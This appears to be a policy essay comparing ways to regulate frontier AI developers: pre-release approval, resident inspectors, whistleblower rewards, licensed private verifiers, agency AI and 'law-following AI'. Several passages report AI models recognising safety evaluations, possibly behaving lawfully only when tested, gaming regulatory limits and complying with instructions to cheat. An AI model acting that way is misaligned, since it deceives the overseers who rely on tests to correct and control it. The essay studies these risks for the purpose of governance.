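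| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | It would set safety standards and could block a release | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

None of these bills is close to becoming law. They will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The July version of FRONTIER had a Republican lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, but he has not formally joined the revision.

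### Approval before release

Requiring approval before release helps regulators because the firm has to prove that its product is safe. If the evidence is unclear, the regulator refuses approval.

In 1960 an American drug company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the safety data were inadequate and kept sending it back. She did not know that the drug caused birth defects. By the time doctors in Europe discovered this, it had harmed thousands of children there and very few in the United States. Kelsey knew much less about the drug than its makers did, but she could block it as long as she wasn't convinced it was safe.

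By early 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026). Because software keeps changing, a maker can file a plan that lists the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Changes within the plan need no new approval. A frontier AI developer could work under a similar plan, with a new review whenever a model passed an agreed level of hacking ability. Rost warns that a capable enough model could game such limits.

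Requiring approval does substantial harm, mostly by delaying or preventing good products. Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after a 1962 law made companies prove their drugs worked. Other economists thought drug companies were running out of easy discoveries anyway.

An overworked agency may also approve things it should not. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this objection to a proposed American system run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, because the requirement would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Drug reviews offer some evidence for this concern. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to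 have serious safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the data.

The United States already has a rough form of approval for frontier models, but no law sets out the test. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, and members of both parties asked it to explain its legal authority (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). The government then asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group, and OpenAI released it widely only after the administration agreed in July (Center for American Progress). Five Democratic senators complained that this oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The MONITOR Act would in effect turn the practice into a licensing law.

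A draft bill that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers would put the burden of proof back on the government. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers would at least know the test in advance. But Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. He is probably right, because an outmatched agency could seldom prove that a risk was imminent.

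Approval before release also doesn't cover models that a developer uses only internally, like the one OpenAI said was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

### Resident inspectors

Resident inspectors work inside a firm full time, which helps the state detect breaches and check what happens after a sanction. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps them at every operating nuclear power plant and rotates each one out after at most seven years. Because the state always keeps inspectors at the firm, their benefit need not fade as a corporate monitor's seems to once the monitor leaves.

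Some of the best evidence that close inspection changes conduct comes from 1983, when a federal supervisor of savings banks moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas and most of its supervisory staff did not follow. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, found that savings banks in the region then took more risks and that more of them failed. The banks had not caused the shortage of examiners, so the shortage probably caused the risk-taking. The examiners visited the banks but were not stationed in them, so the study supports inspection in general more than it supports resident examiners.

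Inspectors stationed on site can still miss serious problems. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, acid ate through the reactor's lid over several years while resident inspectors were there, until only about a centimetre of steel was holding back the coolant. In late 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection, but the agency let the plant run until February 2002. The agency's inspector general concluded that it had done so largely to spare the owner the expense. The owner later admitted that employees had misled the regulator, and agreed to pay $28 million under a deferred prosecution agreement.

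On-site supervision has also failed at banks. About 65 federal examiners worked at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when its London traders lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld information from the examiners, and that the examiners had not followed up on reports of broken risk limits.

People who work beside a company's staff every day may start to see things the company's way. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked Columbia professor David Beim to study its supervision, and one employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Rotating inspectors between companies reduces this, but an inspector who has just learned how one developer trains its models would be hard to replace.

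The SAFE AI Act uses this design. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use as well as before release. Testing before internal use would close the gap that approval leaves. CAISI could also require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow. The sponsors' outline adds civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Schiff had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), but his bill leaves the testing to verification organisations.

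Placing ten evaluators at each of five developers would cost $25 million a year at $500,000 per evaluator, less than the total cost of an average corporate monitorship. The AI Office's trouble with hiring suggests that finding 50 people who could do the work would be much harder than paying them.

### Rewards and protection for whistleblowers

Whistleblowers help an agency detect and prove violations, because an employee can tell it that there is something to find and where the documents are. Under a 2010 law, the SEC pays them 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with sanctions of more than $1 million, and employers may not retaliate against them.

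Paying employees to report fraud probably leads more of them to do so. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 7% for the SEC. In healthcare, where people who report fraud against the government can collect a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare also differs from other industries in other ways, so the gap may overstate the effect of rewards.

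Whistleblowers also seem to lead to heavier sanctions. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) found that cases involving them ended in larger penalties and longer prison sentences, and that regulators opened proceedings sooner. This may be partly because employees report the worst frauds. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compared companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards with companies already exposed under state laws, and estimated that the 2010 law cut the likelihood of fraud by 12% to 22%.

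The state pays the rewards out of penalties, so the main public expense is sorting the tips. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people. AI could make the sorting burden much worse, but it could also help the agency sort the tips.

Rewards would do little to encourage reporting under the present laws on frontier AI. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million, so a 30% reward would be $300,000, and an engineer at a leading developer may have shares worth far more than that. A 3% fine on a developer with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million, and a tenth of that would persuade many people to report, but the EU AI Act offers informants no share. Rewards also work only if a person knows about the violation, and there may be no such person if AI agents do the work and nobody reads what they write.

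### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments license private companies as regulators and require AI firms to buy their services. Jack Clark works at Anthropic, one of the firms that would be regulated. The design is meant to fix detection and supervision by bringing in people and tools that agencies cannot afford.

Hadfield and Clark propose that the government set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions at banks that use AI, and license private regulators to achieve them. To get a licence, a private regulator would have to show that its methods achieve those outcomes. It would then write detailed requirements, monitor its client firms and penalise them for violations. A regulator of banks, for example, might build software that samples transactions automatically. The government would audit the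 private regulators and could revoke their licences. Hadfield and Clark expect competition among private regulators to produce better methods of supervision, which they think the public sector is unlikely to build.

Firms could shop for the most lenient regulator. Enron paid Arthur Andersen, its licensed private overseer, about as much for advice as for auditing.

The best evidence on how to keep private auditors honest comes from Gujarat, an Indian state where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment run with the state's environmental regulator. For some factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that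 a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Private inspection can evidently work if the firm does not choose the inspector.

By that standard, Anthropic's draft bill is weak. It lets developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", but an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the developer. There are only about five frontier developers, so three competing verifiers would average fewer than two clients each, and losing one could cost a verifier half its income.

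Even if the verifiers in such a market were honest, the government would have trouble measuring their success. It can count fraudulent transactions, but catastrophes may be too rare to judge a verifier by. If each of five developers had a 2% chance of a catastrophe every year, one would happen about once in ten years, so the government could license a bad verifier for a long time without finding out.

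The FRONTIER Act comes closest to this design. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, praised the July version for promising a "competitive market of independent verifiers", in a statement reprinted by Capitol Releases. That version had a new Under Secretary of Commerce license these verifiers and gave the Under Secretary's office 180 days to write the rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the only basis for the office was a single line in the bill's definitions. The revised bill omits binding federal safety standards, a central part of Hadfield and Clark's plan, so the government would have less to judge the verifiers by.

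Hashim and colleagues report that the White House, without waiting for Congress, has told frontier developers through a body called the SI Force to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

### AI for the agencies

An agency with good AI could improve at every step of enforcement, from searching filings for breaches to answering a firm's motions. So far, most of the measured results are about detection.

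- Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues (2022), in *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, studied tax audits of Italian sole traders. They estimated that replacing the least productive tenth of audits with ones an algorithm chose would raise the evasion detected by up to 38%.
- French tax officials used software to search aerial photographs for undeclared swimming pools. A trial in nine regions found more than 20,000 and brought in about €10 million.
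- The US Treasury credited machine learning with helping it to recover $1 billion from cheque fraud in fiscal year 2024.
- The SEC searched companies' accounts for signs that they had nudged up their earnings per share to meet forecasts. The first two cases, in 2020, ended in fines of $5 million and $1.5 million.

These projects used older and simpler methods than today's AI agents, so they probably understate what an agency could do now. But most of the people they caught were small taxpayers or ordinary criminals, and none of the results came from a contest with a large firm that had comparable AI. The IRS has started to pursue larger targets, and in 2023 it used AI to help choose 75 very large partnerships to audit. Such cases can take many years, as Microsoft's has.

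Agencies would usually have to buy their AI from the industry, and sometimes from the firm they are investigating. Google and the consultancy Capgemini supplied the French software, which posed little problem because the targets were homeowners with pools. The Hugging Face attack was a harder case. METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, wrote a 91-page report on it without pay. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) reports that they lacked some of the relevant files and relied on $400,000 of credits from OpenAI to use its models. A supplier in that position could cut off the investigators' access or, depending on the contract, see their queries.

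An agency can avoid this by running an open model on its own computers, but that model may be worse. In the tax experiment by Blair-Stanek and colleagues, Meta's open Llama 3.3 accepted 31 of the 36 deliberately broken schemes as viable and 11 as legally correct, while OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 as viable. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and open models have improved since, so the gap may be different today. The agency could also buy from a rival of the firm under investigation, as long as the rivals do not share an interest in weak enforcement.

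### AI that refuses to break the law

The last design aims to prevent violations, so that the state has less to detect and prove. *Law-Following AI*, a law review article, proposes putting legal duties directly on AI agents and requiring developers to build agents that obey them. Such an agent would work loyally for its owner but refuse illegal orders.

The alternative is an "AI henchman", the article's term for an AI that obeys the law only when that serves its owner, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. A henchman is the ideal employee for the firm in Becker's model. Human employees are less reliable accomplices. Some of Volkswagen's engineers objected to the cheating software, and Uber's staff went to a newspaper.

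Experiments suggest that AI models do not reliably refuse dishonest instructions by default. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) told people and several language models to cheat for someone else's profit, and the models were much more likely to comply. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' cheating but did not eliminate it. The models tested are now old. Developers already instruct their agents to follow the law, and the article takes this as a sign that law-following agents are a realistic goal.

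A government could enforce the duty by fining people who use agents that would break the law, canceling the legal effect of what those agents do, or keeping them off large computing systems. In the most sensitive settings, anyone who wanted to use an agent would first have to show that it follows the law. This requirement is meant mainly for government work, because officials are often immune from lawsuits. The article does not settle where else it would be justified, which laws an agent must follow, or how much legal risk an agent may take.

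How a law-following agent should act when the law is unclear matters a great deal for large firms, whose disputes are often about grey areas. It is hard to say whether such an agent should have helped Apple design its 27% commission. An agent that refuses whenever a court might object will turn down a lot of lawful work, but one that refuses only clear crimes will go on finding loopholes. Using the loopholes in the SocioHack experiment broke no rule, so a duty to obey the law might not have stopped the model.

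Testing is the other weak point. Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised safety evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy. An agent that follows the law only when it detects signs of a test would behave like Volkswagen's engine software, possibly without any engineer having intended it. A frontier developer also trains its own agents, so it could keep a less law-abiding version for itself unless someone inspected its internal systems.

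### Can good design make up for the gap?

Rost compared five ways of governing AI and added nuclear inspections as an analogy. He rated each on six criteria, such as accountability and the power to correct or stop a system. The FDA's regime for medical devices was strained on one criterion. The EU AI Act and American oversight of sentencing software were each strained on three. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models but cannot compel developers to do anything, was strained or failing on four. Developers' voluntary commitments were strained or failing on all six.

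The FDA oversees more complicated systems than the sentencing courts do, but its regime did better. Rost concludes that good institutions can still make up for a capability gap "at least within the current range". The criteria that held up best depend more on authority than on understanding, because a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how a system works.

This modestly supports the optimists. One person assigned all the ratings, and the regimes that oversee the most capable systems are also the youngest and weakest, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a system's capability from the effect of a new, weak regime. The FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI. Rost also suspects that good design stops helping beyond some threshold. Tests can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, whereas nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges.

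Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, is more pessimistic. At the event that Broadband Breakfast covered, he warned of a "tokenocracy", in which only people with access to chips and AI models can do the research needed to hold developers accountable. His main example was the report on the Hugging Face attack. The report did not answer basic questions, including how far the hack went into OpenAI's systems.

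The example only partly supports his conclusion. A government could easily afford $400,000, which is less than the assumed yearly cost of a single resident evaluator. The investigators also lacked files, which more computing power would not have given them. A law can require a developer to hand over files and let inspectors use its best internal models. Frazier's argument would become stronger if checking a model came to require as much computing power as the developer uses, or if only another AI from the same company could check it.

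A regulator with less technical capacity than a firm can still block the firm's models, but it is more likely to block safe ones in the process. Suppose developers finish 20 models in a year and 2 are dangerous. An agency that cannot tell them apart must either approve all 20 or block all 20. If its tests catch half the dangerous models and wrongly flag a tenth of the safe ones, it lets one dangerous model through and blocks about two safe ones, which a government might be able to defend. An agency therefore needs both the power to stop models and the ability to test them. The draft SAFE AI Act would introduce these at different times. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the government would often have to rely on the developer to tell it when to halt a model.
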